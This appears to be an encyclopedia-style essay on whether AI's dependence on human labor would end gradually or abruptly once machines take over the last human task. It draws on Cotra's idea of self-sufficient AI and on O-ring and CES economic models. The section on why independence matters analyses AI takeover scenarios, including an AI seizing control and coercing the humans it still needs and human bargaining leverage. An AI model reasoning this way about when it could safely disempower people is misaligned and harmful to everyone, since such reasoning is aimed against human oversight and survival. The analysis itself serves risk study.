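# Weakest-link bottlenecks and the end of AI reliance on human labor: would dependence end abruptly?

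## What it means for AI to depend on human labor

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips in data centers, which need electricity from power plants, and a long chain of factories and mines supplies both. People build, operate and repair most of this equipment, so AI depends on human labor in the sense that it would soon stop if people stopped working. Companies are handing more of the work to machines, and it is an open question how the dependence would end if this continued. It might fade gradually with each job that machines take over, or it might stay total until they take over the last human job and then end at once. The second view, the threshold claim, draws on the economic idea of weak links, which holds that the scarcest or worst-performed task in a process limits the output of the whole.

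### If everyone vanished

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed testing AI's dependence on human labor by asking whether AI systems could carry on if every human suddenly died. Today they could not. All human work would stop at once, but AI systems could go without some of it for longer than the rest, so the failures would happen in sequence.

Electricity would fail first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column written after the blackout of August 2003, the power-plant engineer Una estimated how long each type of plant in the US and Canada would run unattended. Coal plants had a critical alarm that required an operator every one to three hours, and many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines can run for days with little attention, but the pipelines would probably hold their pressure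 for only one to three days. Nuclear plants might last up to a week, and dams for weeks. The grid is more fragile than its most durable plants because failures spread. The 2003 blackout knocked out more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even with operators on duty. Una guessed that most of the two countries would be dark within a day. National Geographic likewise gives fossil-fuel plants 24 hours or less. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and supplies far less now, so the exact figure is uncertain, but electricity would still fail first even if it lasted a few days longer.

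Data centers would briefly outlast the grid. Their diesel generators start within 10 to 20 seconds, and *Diesel Generators*, a textbook chapter from the University of Texas at Arlington, reports that commercial operators often design for 72 hours or more of backup power. Cooling is the vulnerable part of the switch to generators because servers on battery power keep producing heat while the chillers are stopped, as Wild (2026) explains in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*. In one outage that his engineering firm simulated, with no battery-backed pumps and no tank of chilled water, temperatures exceeded their limits within seconds. Liquid-cooled AI hardware is even more sensitive. A trainer quoted in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* warns that a very brief interruption in the flow can do permanent damage. A well-designed site would get through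 the switch without staff, then run out of diesel. Most of today's AI would probably be off within a week or so, before much of the equipment had worn out.

Even if the power somehow stayed on, there would be nobody to repair the hardware. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run at Meta on 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, meets a failure every 18 minutes. In a smaller run, on about 32,000 GPUs, hardware accounted for 78% of the interruptions. Software handles many of these by finding the faulty server and dropping it from the job, but the server stays broken. Software also can't handle some faults. When servers computed wrong numbers without raising an error, engineers needed between several hours and several days to find the cause. Training across a whole cluster is unusually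 vulnerable to hardware faults, so a system that only answered queries would decline more slowly, but it would still decline if nobody replaced broken parts.

Spare parts would run out next, and then chips. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, but the plants that make replacements would fail much sooner. Their most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come from one Dutch company, ASML. On its *Customer Support* page, ASML reports that it fills over 99% of parts requests within 24 hours, from stocks it keeps near its customers. The machines also need a "small army of technicians", according to Evertiq's trade-press report *ASML*, and would stop working without them. If one stage of the supply chain failed, the others could not replace it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists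 several stages that are not interchangeable, including ASML's lithography, TSMC's chip fabrication in Taiwan, and high-bandwidth memory from a handful of Korean and US firms. A halt in mining would probably take effect last, since factories could first use up the quartz and metals already mined.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls AI that would pass the test "self-sufficient AI". She defines it as AI systems that, together with their machines and supply chains, could maintain and reproduce themselves indefinitely if all humans vanished. The definition covers the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. By "indefinitely" she means until the AI population runs into hard physical limits. She proposed the milestone as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", which she finds too vague to forecast.

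AI could be capable of every job in the chain and still not be self-sufficient, because it must also be deployed in those jobs. Suppose AI systems could run power plants through robots, but people still ran them. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and place enough robots before the power failed, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way around this. She expects deployment to follow capability closely, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks delaying it by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers will want to automate their own operations as fast as they can.

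Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects a much longer lag. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots, and he does not think the prototype exists yet. He points to delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well but still have not spread everywhere, and to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to become common.

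This difference affects when Cotra and Lee expect self-sufficient AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a joint interview in the magazine Asterisk. They share a definition of the term, so their forecasts are about the same event. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years, and she wrote in a January post that it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgments. Cotra assumes that companies automate physical work and software in parallel while AI gets much more intelligent overall. She also gives real weight to the possibility that very advanced AI skips robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee extrapolates from the slow progress of robotics so far.

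### Tasks, complements and essential tasks

A task is a unit of work that production needs and that a person or a machine can do, such as driving a mine truck or replacing a worn pump. A task is automated when a machine takes it over from a person. Tasks are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, just as a better tractor makes an hour of a farmer's time worth more. A task is essential if output falls to zero without it, however well the other tasks are done.

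In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming to show how much machines can contribute while people remain essential. A modern farm's yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, and by 100% without people, because the harvesters would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100%, as one should expect of complements. In her view, every major sector of the economy is still in this position and always has been. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which a sector first produces anything at all without humans, even if it does so poorly.

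Lee sees the same pattern inside single jobs. A robot may eventually do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1% needs a person, somebody still has to be at the mine.

### Running, reproducing and growing

Whether AI can keep running without people and whether it can reproduce without them are separate questions with different answers, though writers on this subject often conflate them. To keep running, AI must repair its power supply, buildings and chips, and replace them as they wear out. Reproducing is more demanding. AI systems could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by shrinking their models and making their code more efficient, but those savings run out, and further copies then require more mines, chip plants and power stations. Over a long enough period, the difference between what the two require narrows. If chips last five to seven years, an AI population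 that cannot make chips cannot keep running for decades either, unless it has a very large stock of them.

Much of the theory on automation is about economic growth, which is a separate matter from dependence on human labor. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds compelling the argument that automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks in production and bring explosive growth. But a bottleneck in growth theory differs from an essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or the value of a little more of it.

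Whether human labor is essential and whether it is a bottleneck are separate questions. If a factory of any size needs exactly one person to hold the key, that person is essential but never limits the factory's growth. If expert tuning doubles a factory's output, the tuning becomes more valuable as the factory expands, which makes it a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, but the factory can still produce without it. So a model in which growth takes off after the last task is automated is not enough to determine when AI could survive alone. At adequacy, machines could survive alone but would still lose most of their output if people disappeared.

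### The threshold claim

The claim that dependence stays total and then ends at once follows from four premises:

1. Every task in the AI production chain is essential.
2. The list of tasks never changes.
3. Nothing stored can stand in for a missing task.
4. Machines take over the tasks one at a time, so there is a last one.

Therefore AI's dependence on human labor ends when machines take over that last task, and not before.

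Suppose a production chain has 1,000 tasks, all of them necessary. Without people, it produces nothing whether machines do 10 of the tasks or 999, and produces something only when they do all 1,000. Machines count as taking over a task here only when they are deployed to do it. If a robot could do the last job but has not been deployed, the chain depends on people as much as before.

The argument depends most on the first premise. If some of the remaining human tasks only improve the product or speed up the work, the chain could start to produce a little without people while they still had plenty to do in it. The second premise fails if engineers can change a process so that it no longer needs a task that is hard to automate. The third is already false over short periods, as the diesel tanks show, but stocks matter only if they could last long enough for machines to learn or rebuild what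 is missing. Without the fourth, the end would be at least as abrupt. If one kind of robot took over the last 50 tasks in the same year, dependence would end even more suddenly, though there would be no single last task.

A sharp threshold might not be visible. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Companies are also unlikely to test this by removing them, since nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could only just run it.

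### Why the end of dependence matters

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to exist. AI Impacts argues in a post that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, since people run the grid and make the chips. If it planned to learn their work afterwards, it would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. Practicing first would be hard to hide, because people can spot an AI that is running its own chip plant much more easily than one that is lying about its goals. One reader objected that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions, which seems fair. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to pursue them.

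An AI that did not care about its own survival would need much less than self-sufficiency to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do it. One is the ability to keep operating without human support, because some people would survive the collapse of society and the AI would still have to kill them. It would only have to keep operating for a limited time.

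Dependence can also protect people even if the AI has no foresight. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of humans and a population of AI systems, in which people restore the systems after failures. If AI cannot restore itself, fewer systems are restored as the human population shrinks, and fewer systems do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AI therefore never drives the human population to zero. However, this feedback takes time and would be little help against a sudden catastrophe.

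Cotra thinks AI could plausibly seize and keep control of the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs, coercing them if necessary. How much those people could hope for would depend partly on how much the AI would lose without them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) presents a bargaining model in which independence is the fraction of its productivity, from 0 to 1, that AI would keep without human support. In this model, an AI that cares nothing for people and fears no retaliation leaves them at most the fraction it would lose. If independence rises smoothly, people can see their leverage shrinking and act while they still have some. They get no such warning if the threshold claim is right, because independence stays at 0 until AI can do the last task that requires people. Even then, independence need not jump straight to 1. AI that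 could barely manage alone would still gain a lot from human help, so people would probably keep some bargaining power for a while after AI could survive without them.

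## Why one missing task can stop production

Economists model the first premise of the threshold claim, that every task in the AI production chain is essential, in two ways. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. In a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, the quantities of the tasks combine, and a single number determines how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. In both models, output can fall to zero when a task is missing entirely. They differ on what happens when a task is done badly or too little of it is done, which would probably be the case when machines first took over the last human job.

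### When qualities multiply

The O-ring idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. He named it after the seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In his model, making a product takes n tasks. Each task has a quality q from 0 to 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when a given worker does that task. Setting capital aside, expected output is

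Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 give 0.90 of the full value. If one of them drops to 0.5, the product keeps only 0.46 of its value, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 0.5. Kremer's own example is an economy where quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, however many other tasks there are.

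More workers can't make up for worse ones within a single production line, just as two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. But output stops completely only if the quality of some task is exactly zero. Suppose machines do 999 of 1,000 tasks perfectly and ruin the last one 99 times in 100. The chain still delivers 1% of its normal output, so it has reached what Cotra calls adequacy. It would be far from self-sufficient, because it would use up about 100 sets of inputs for each good product and probably could not replace its own worn-out parts. If the machines improved steadily at the last task, output would rise steadily too.

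Multiplication can also produce a sudden change even when there is no last task. If all 1,000 tasks have a quality of 0.99, the chain delivers less than 0.01% of its full output. At 0.999 it delivers 37%, and at 0.9999 it delivers 90%. A long chain run by slightly unreliable machines could therefore go from almost no output to near-normal output while each machine improved by about one percentage point.

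That calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any one of them ruins the product, but real production can tolerate some failures. Kremer describes how Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Such inspection avoids wasting later work on a defective product. Kremer also mentions backups, such as a second pilot. If either of two machines can do a task and each fails independently half the time, the task fails only a quarter of the time.

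The number of tasks also depends partly on how the work is described. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can count as one task at a quality of 0.97, or as separate ordering, serving and billing tasks at about 0.99 each, with the same output. A chain's fragility depends on the number of separate ways it can go wrong, which doesn't change when the same work is listed as more tasks. But "the last human task" becomes less definite than the threshold claim suggests, since one person's remaining job could count as one task or as twenty.

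### When quantities combine

The CES function is about how much of each task gets done:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here X is the amount of each task, the weights a add up to 1, and ρ is a number below 1 that determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The elasticity measures how much firms change the mix of two tasks when their relative price changes. If σ is 0.5 and human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work, firms reduce the ratio of human to machine work by about 5%.

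The table gives total output for a process with ten equally important tasks when nine are at their normal level and the tenth falls short.

| σ | Tenth task at half | Tenth task at 1% | Tenth task at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 0 |
| 1 | 93% | 63% | 0 |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 81% |

When σ is near 0, the scarcest task sets total output, and extra work on the other tasks is wasted. Economists call this a Leontief function. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on the other tasks helps a little, but every task is still essential. In this range ρ is negative, so as X shrinks toward zero, X^ρ grows without limit and output falls to zero. At σ = 1, the function becomes a weighted product, and output is still zero if any task is at zero. Above 1, no task is essential. At σ = 2, losing one of the ten tasks entirely reduces output by 19%.

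So the first premise holds in a CES world if σ is 1 or less and fails if it is higher. Up to σ = 1, easier substitution means dependence would end more abruptly, because a small amount of the missing task restores more of the output. In the table, machines that do 1% of the last task bring back 1% of output when σ is near 0 and 63% when σ = 1.

The CES product at σ = 1 looks like Kremer's O-ring formula, but halving one of ten tasks reduces output by 7% in the CES case and by 50% in the O-ring case, where each task has an exponent of 1 instead of 1/10. A CES producer can also make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, because quantities have no upper limit, whereas quality in the O-ring case can't rise above perfect.

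*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why some countries are so much poorer than others, combines complementary inputs with consumer goods that substitute easily for one another. Shoppers can buy something else when one product disappears, but a factory often can't do without a missing part. AI depends on people mostly for inputs, such as chips and electricity, so consumers' ability to switch products is little help.

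The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, think O-ring logic is strong for individual workers and much weaker for whole economies. On their podcast they put its relative importance at roughly 80% for individuals and 20 to 30% for economies. These are rough personal judgments, but they rest on the sensible argument that an economy can switch between processes with different weak links. Benzell notes that the space shuttle was once the only way to get to space, and now there are two or three.

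Switching has limits, though. Kremer describes how McDonald's in Russia had to arrange its own beef production because it couldn't buy good enough beef locally and wasn't allowed to import it. He adds that firms that produce their own supplies in this way become vulnerable to a breakdown anywhere along a longer chain. AI systems without people would be in a similar position for everything people now supply. They could switch to another process only if it needed no people either.

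### Why a firm might automate several tasks at once

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's multiplication of task qualities to a single job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains their model. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. Splitting the time evenly maximizes output, giving each task a quality of ah/n and the whole job an output of (ah/n)ⁿ.

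The firm can also rent a machine for any task. The machine works at a fixed quality θ and costs r. Once machines do k of the tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the n − k that remain, so output becomes

Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time the focus mechanism. Because of it, automating one task changes the value of automating the next, so a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately.

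A job with four tasks shows how this leads to bundles. The worker's quality is 1 on each task when the time is split evenly, so output is also 1. Machines of the same quality rent for 1.5 units of output each. If the firm rents one, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three tasks. Output rises to 1.33³, or 2.37, but the gain of 1.37 does not cover the rent. With a second machine, the worker has twice the original time for each of the last two tasks, and output rises by a further 1.63 to 4. Together the two machines add 3 units of output, which just covers their rent. If machine quality rises from slightly below 1 to slightly above it, the firm goes straight from no machines to two.

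This result supports abruptness, because a smooth improvement in technology can change who does the work in jumps. But it does not imply that the last jump will include the last human task. In the four-task job, a third machine becomes worth using when machine quality reaches about 1.24. The worker then spends all day on the one remaining task and does it at a quality of 4. If the wage stays below the job's original output, the firm has no reason to replace the worker until machines are also about four times as good as the worker originally was. Machines could do the whole job well before then. At a machine quality of 1.5, four machines alone would produce about 5 units, five times the original output, but the firm would still prefer three machines and a person, because together they would produce 13.5.

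However, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out that automating a worker's last task saves the entire wage, whereas automating one task out of 20 leaves the worker on the payroll. A $10 million investment is therefore much easier to justify for the last task than for the first. One reader of the article concluded that such jobs would disappear overnight, after years of their workers becoming more and more valuable. That could well happen where wages have risen a lot, but the production chain would still depend on people if anyone else in it had an essential task.

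Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise a worker's income, because the remaining human work is worth more when the other tasks are done better. This finding is only about wages, and a worker can be valuable without being essential. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on pay becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible option, because the worker is worth more but the firm also has a better alternative.

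How large the jumps are depends on how well people can use the time that machines free up. In the formula, doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. If the worker's quality were already close to perfect, as q can be in Kremer's model, focusing on fewer tasks would add little, and firms would have less reason to rent machines in bundles. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) allows for workers who can move effort between tasks only partly or not at all, which seems more realistic for many jobs. *Automation Enables Specialization* provides some direct evidence for the mechanism from a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the goods and collect the payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over payments, and the experiment supported the prediction that automating one task leads people to put more effort into the rest. It did not test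 whether firms automate in bundles.

Learning could also cause jumps in output. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Being able to automate the first few tasks in a related group then adds little or no output, because workers still do some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the rest of the group adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

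### When neighboring steps go together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how the order of steps in a job can produce sudden changes. In the model, making a product requires every step in a fixed sequence. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with a person checking only the last one. For example, a data scientist might let AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then read only the report.

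Chaining AI steps together saves checking time, but a chain fails more often than a single step because every step must succeed. If one check takes time t and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …), because each failure requires another attempt and another check. The probabilities multiply as in the O-ring model, but here a failure adds checking time instead of ruining the product.

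One example shows how a firm can end up giving AI a step it is bad at. The first of three steps takes a person 25 units of time. AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking it takes as long as doing it. The second takes a person 6 units, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 units to do or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If the firm minimized human time on each step separately, a person would do the first two and AI the third, taking 35.4 units of human time on average. If AI does all three, only about one attempt in four succeeds, but a person checks only the final result, which takes 4 units per attempt, so the average total is 15.6. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI the second step as well, even though AI usually fails at it.

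The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps that suit AI alternate with two that don't, and the firm uses no AI. When the same four steps are rearranged so that the two suitable ones are next to each other, the firm uses AI for both.

As AI improves, the best way to divide work between people and AI changes at certain thresholds. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with an easy step and a hard one, which take a person 14 units of time. AI quality, from 0 to 1, is the chance that AI succeeds on the easy step. Its chance on the hard step is that number raised to the 11th power. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, AI does both steps in a chain.

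AI takes over the hard step suddenly, but human labor does not suddenly disappear. The process needs about 10.3 units of human time both just before and just after the switch, because the firm switches at the point where the two arrangements take the same amount of human time. After the switch, each small improvement in AI saves more than 25 times as much human time as it did before. Even with perfect AI, the process still needs 4 units of human time for checking.

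The evidence for chaining covers its everyday pattern, not these thresholds. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use the AI model Claude with lists of the tasks in more than 850 occupations and 525 groups of business processes. They found that AI is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighboring ones. A language model inferred the order of tasks for the occupations, while practitioners had recorded the order for the business processes. The data cover AI use within existing jobs and do not show whether firms reorganize suddenly as AI improves. They also provide little evidence about work such as repairing power lines or running a mine.

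Demirer and colleagues also connect their model to the CES function. In the model, no firm can replace one kind of work with another, because every product needs all its steps. But firms differ in how well they use AI, so when checking AI's work becomes cheaper, more of the economy's output comes from firms that gain from AI. Under some further assumptions, the economy as a whole then behaves like a CES function with σ below 1. This helps explain how economies could be more flexible than individual workers, as Benzell and Fradkin argue. But moving production between firms doesn't remove the need for people if every firm needs at least one, and with σ below 1 the economy's output without human labor is still zero.

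### Firms that can still hire

In both models, firms can hire people for a wage and compare that cost with the cost of machines. If AI systems lost access to humans, production would instead depend on whether a machine could do each task at all, even at enormous cost, and whether that machine was already in place.

Gans and Goldfarb assume that a firm can rent a machine for every task, so a worker in their model can be worth the wage without being essential. If the worker in the four-task job disappeared when machine quality was 1.5, output would stop until a fourth machine arrived, then recover to about 5 units.

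Demirer and colleagues assume instead that a person must check every chain. Without people, output in their model is zero forever, even if AI never makes a mistake. In practice, a chain might run unchecked. In the three-step example, about three-quarters of its output would then be faulty, and the damage would depend on whether later stages could detect or tolerate the faults. An AI that could do the checking would remove the problem, but the model doesn't include that option. The recovery in one model and the permanent stop in the other both follow from what the economists assumed machines could do, so neither is evidence about whether human work in the AI supply chain is essential.

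A firm that had automated every one of its own tasks would still depend on the people who build, deliver and repair the machines it rents. This dependence is easy to miss because those people work for another company and the firm sees only the rental price. Without them, the firm would stop producing once its machines wore out.

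## How replaceable the remaining human tasks are

The first premise of the threshold claim, that every task in the AI production chain is essential, holds in a CES model only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1 or less. Economists have estimated σ thousands of times, usually between machines and workers rather than between tasks, and the more careful estimates tend to be below 1. These estimates seem to support the premise, but they all come from economies with plenty of workers, while the premise is about what happens when there are none.

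### Dependence and growth have different cutoffs

Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks, divided between people and machines. If σ is 2 and the people disappear, output falls to 1% of normal when machines do one task, to 25% when they do five and to 81% when they do nine. Dependence on people therefore fades a little with each task machines take over. If σ is 1 or less, output without people is zero until machines do all ten tasks.

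The cutoff for growth is slightly different. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that a fixed supply of labor caps output when σ is below 1, but not when σ is exactly 1. The table shows both cutoffs for the ten-task process when people do only the tenth task.

| σ | Output if nobody does the tenth task | Ceiling on output if the other nine tasks grow without limit |
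|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.7 times normal |
| 0.45 | 0 | 6.6 times normal |
| 0.87 | 0 | About 5 million times normal |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 81% of normal | None |

At σ = 1, a thousandfold increase in the output of the nine machine tasks raises total output about 500-fold, and further increases raise it without limit. But total output would still drop to zero if the people doing the tenth task left, so the economy could grow forever and remain completely dependent on human labor.

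The exact value of σ therefore matters far more for growth than for dependence. Output is zero without the people who do the last task whether σ is 0.45 or 0.87, but while they still do it, automation could achieve far more at the higher value.

### How economists estimate σ

Most studies estimate σ between labor and capital (machines, buildings and software) by comparing changes in wages and machine prices with changes in how much machinery firms use per worker. But technology changes at the same time, so firms may be buying more machines because the machines got better.

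In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They estimated a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole economy and rejected a value of 1. Most estimates for single industries did not differ significantly from the whole-economy estimate.

A larger survey produced a lower estimate. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Imprecise studies reported higher values, as one would expect if researchers preferred to publish large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with better methods reduced it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.6. They considered studies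 better if they compared industries rather than countries and used the price of capital as well as wages, but they acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

Knoblach and colleagues attribute the wide variation in estimates mainly to different assumptions about technological change, while Gechert and colleagues find that those assumptions make little systematic difference. The two surveys cover much of the same literature, so their agreement that σ is below 1 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be. A more recent estimate, by Young (2025), is between 0.4 and 0.5. Young fitted a CES function with capital, labor and purchased inputs to US industry data, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of how automation has contributed to growth.

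Some kinds of capital may replace workers more easily. Using data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020, Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that capital in information technology and intellectual property had an elasticity of substitution with labor above 1, while traditional capital, such as buildings, complemented labor. Since AI is information technology, this is the most important exception to the pattern.

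### From machines and workers to tasks

The σ in the first premise measures how well one task can make up for another, and none of these numbers is an estimate of it. Suppose machines in a warehouse pick the goods and people pack them. If wages rise, the company can increase machinery per worker in two ways. It can put more effort into picking and less into packing, perhaps by using simpler wrapping, which is substitution between tasks. Or it can buy packing robots, which moves a task from people to machines without changing the amount of packing. An estimate of σ between capital and labor counts both responses.

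Jones and Tonetti conclude that the capital-labor elasticity is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Most estimates for capital and labor fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they use 0.3 for tasks. By the same argument, Jerbashian's result could be consistent with essential tasks, because computers may replace workers easily by taking over whole tasks even if no task can replace another. But an upper limit above 1 doesn't show whether tasks are essential, so his estimate doesn't support the first premise either.

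Other economists skip this step. *Explosive growth from AI automation* applies the range of 0.45 to 0.87 directly to tasks and treats values below about 0.33 as probably too low. If σ is 0.5 and people concentrate on the last 10% of tasks while machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, its formula gives a 100-fold increase in output. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the increase would be about 27-fold.

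Jones and Tonetti also offer evidence from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other work, US businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. The share grew in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1. The fall is more striking because computers spread to many new tasks over the same period, which should have pushed the share up. However, this evidence compares computing with everything else combined, so it can't show whether any particular human task is essential.

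A more direct test is whether slow progress in one input holds back the industries that use it. An earlier study found that uneven innovation among suppliers had hurt US productivity. Fernald and Piga (2023) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* with better but less detailed industry data, and found that uneven innovation was, if anything, good for growth. They concluded that the harm was "short of proven fact". Their result counts somewhat against strong complementarity between industries, though an input that improves slowly can still be far from absent.

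Even a reliable estimate of σ below 1 would show only that the tasks are essential, not that people are. In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Gans and Goldfarb's, machines could do every task at some cost, so people need not be essential even if every task is.

### The dispute over remote work

Matthew Barnett argued for a much higher σ in a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI. He asked what would happen if AI automated all the work that can be done from home while people still did the physical work. He used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in US occupations and found that 34% could be done from home. The effect of automating these tasks depends on σ between remote and in-person work.

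Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of US workers started working from home. US output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020. He thinks it would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He attributes much of the actual fall to people who stopped working altogether. Fitting a CES function to the data gave a σ of 12.9, but he warns against taking that number seriously.

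Barnett also used skilled and unskilled labor as a rough proxy for remote and in-person work. A survey of 682 estimates suggests a σ of about 4 between them after correcting for publication bias. In the scenario Barnett considers more likely, σ is 10 and the US economy grows more than tenfold once AI expands remote labor 100- to 1,000-fold. In his pessimistic scenario, σ is 0.5, a value he takes from studies of food and other goods, and the economy still doubles.

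The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ, because the work that moved home was the work best suited to it. Power-plant operators, farm workers and nurses mostly kept going in. Government spending also supported output. Barnett notes that much office work may have been possible remotely all along, and that people did it in person for a small gain in productivity. He argues that this wouldn't change his conclusion about growth, since AI could then automate a larger share of the economy. But it would matter for dependence, because the pandemic would then show that people can do office work at home, and would provide almost no evidence about replacing work that someone has to do on site.

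Barnett's preferred σ of 10 implies that the economy could do without in-person work, though he was estimating growth and never claimed this. With remote work at 34% of tasks, the CES formula gives 30% of normal output when nobody does any in-person work. If AI also expanded remote work a thousandfold, output would be about 300 times normal, even with nobody running the power plants. The grid would probably fail within days without its operators, so σ can't stay at 10 as in-person work falls to zero.

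The usual reply to Barnett is that an economy is a chain of sectors, and its overall σ can fall as one input grows. For example, suppose customers regard online banks and branch banks as interchangeable, and each hour of work produces one unit of banking. An online bank needs three hours of remote work for every hour of in-person work looking after its servers and buildings, and a branch bank needs the reverse. Neither can change its ratio. With 50 hours each of remote and in-person work, the two types of bank together produce 100 units.

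At first, an extra hour of remote work fully makes up for a lost hour of in-person work, because customers move from branch banks to online ones. An economist measuring σ at this stage would find it extremely high. But once remote work reaches 150 hours, all banking is online and output is 200 units. Further remote work then adds nothing, so σ is effectively zero.

If in-person work shrinks while remote work stays at 50 hours, output falls by one unit for each lost hour until about 17 hours of in-person work are left. After that, output falls by four units for each lost hour and reaches zero when no in-person work is left. In-person work is therefore essential throughout, even where it seems easy to replace based on σ.

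Real firms can adjust their mix of work, so the change would be less sudden than in this example. How far σ would fall in a real economy depends on how flexible each sector is, and nobody has good estimates for changes as large as those Barnett considers. In a review of GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, Ben Golub called its fixed measure of complementarity between human labor and AI a significant limitation, because the relationship is likely to change as AI improves. For example, AI that does routine tasks makes experienced workers more valuable, but later AI might replace or supervise them.

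### What happens at zero

The same problem affects the estimates below 1. Every study of σ uses data from economies where people do a large share of the work. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, labor has received about 65% of income on average in the US private business sector since 1950. The data show how firms respond when labor becomes somewhat more expensive. Predictions about an economy with no labor come from the CES formula, which assumes that σ stays the same however little labor is used.

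Economists use that assumption mainly because it is convenient. Most macroeconomic models simply postulate a production function for the whole economy, as Emmanuel Farhi and a co-author point out, and it is usually a CES function. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that σ may be high when labor is abundant and low when it is scarce, or the other way round. Growiec and Mućk (2015) relaxed the assumption by developing functions in which σ changes with capital per worker, but they estimated them on postwar US data, which include no period when the economy had almost no workers.

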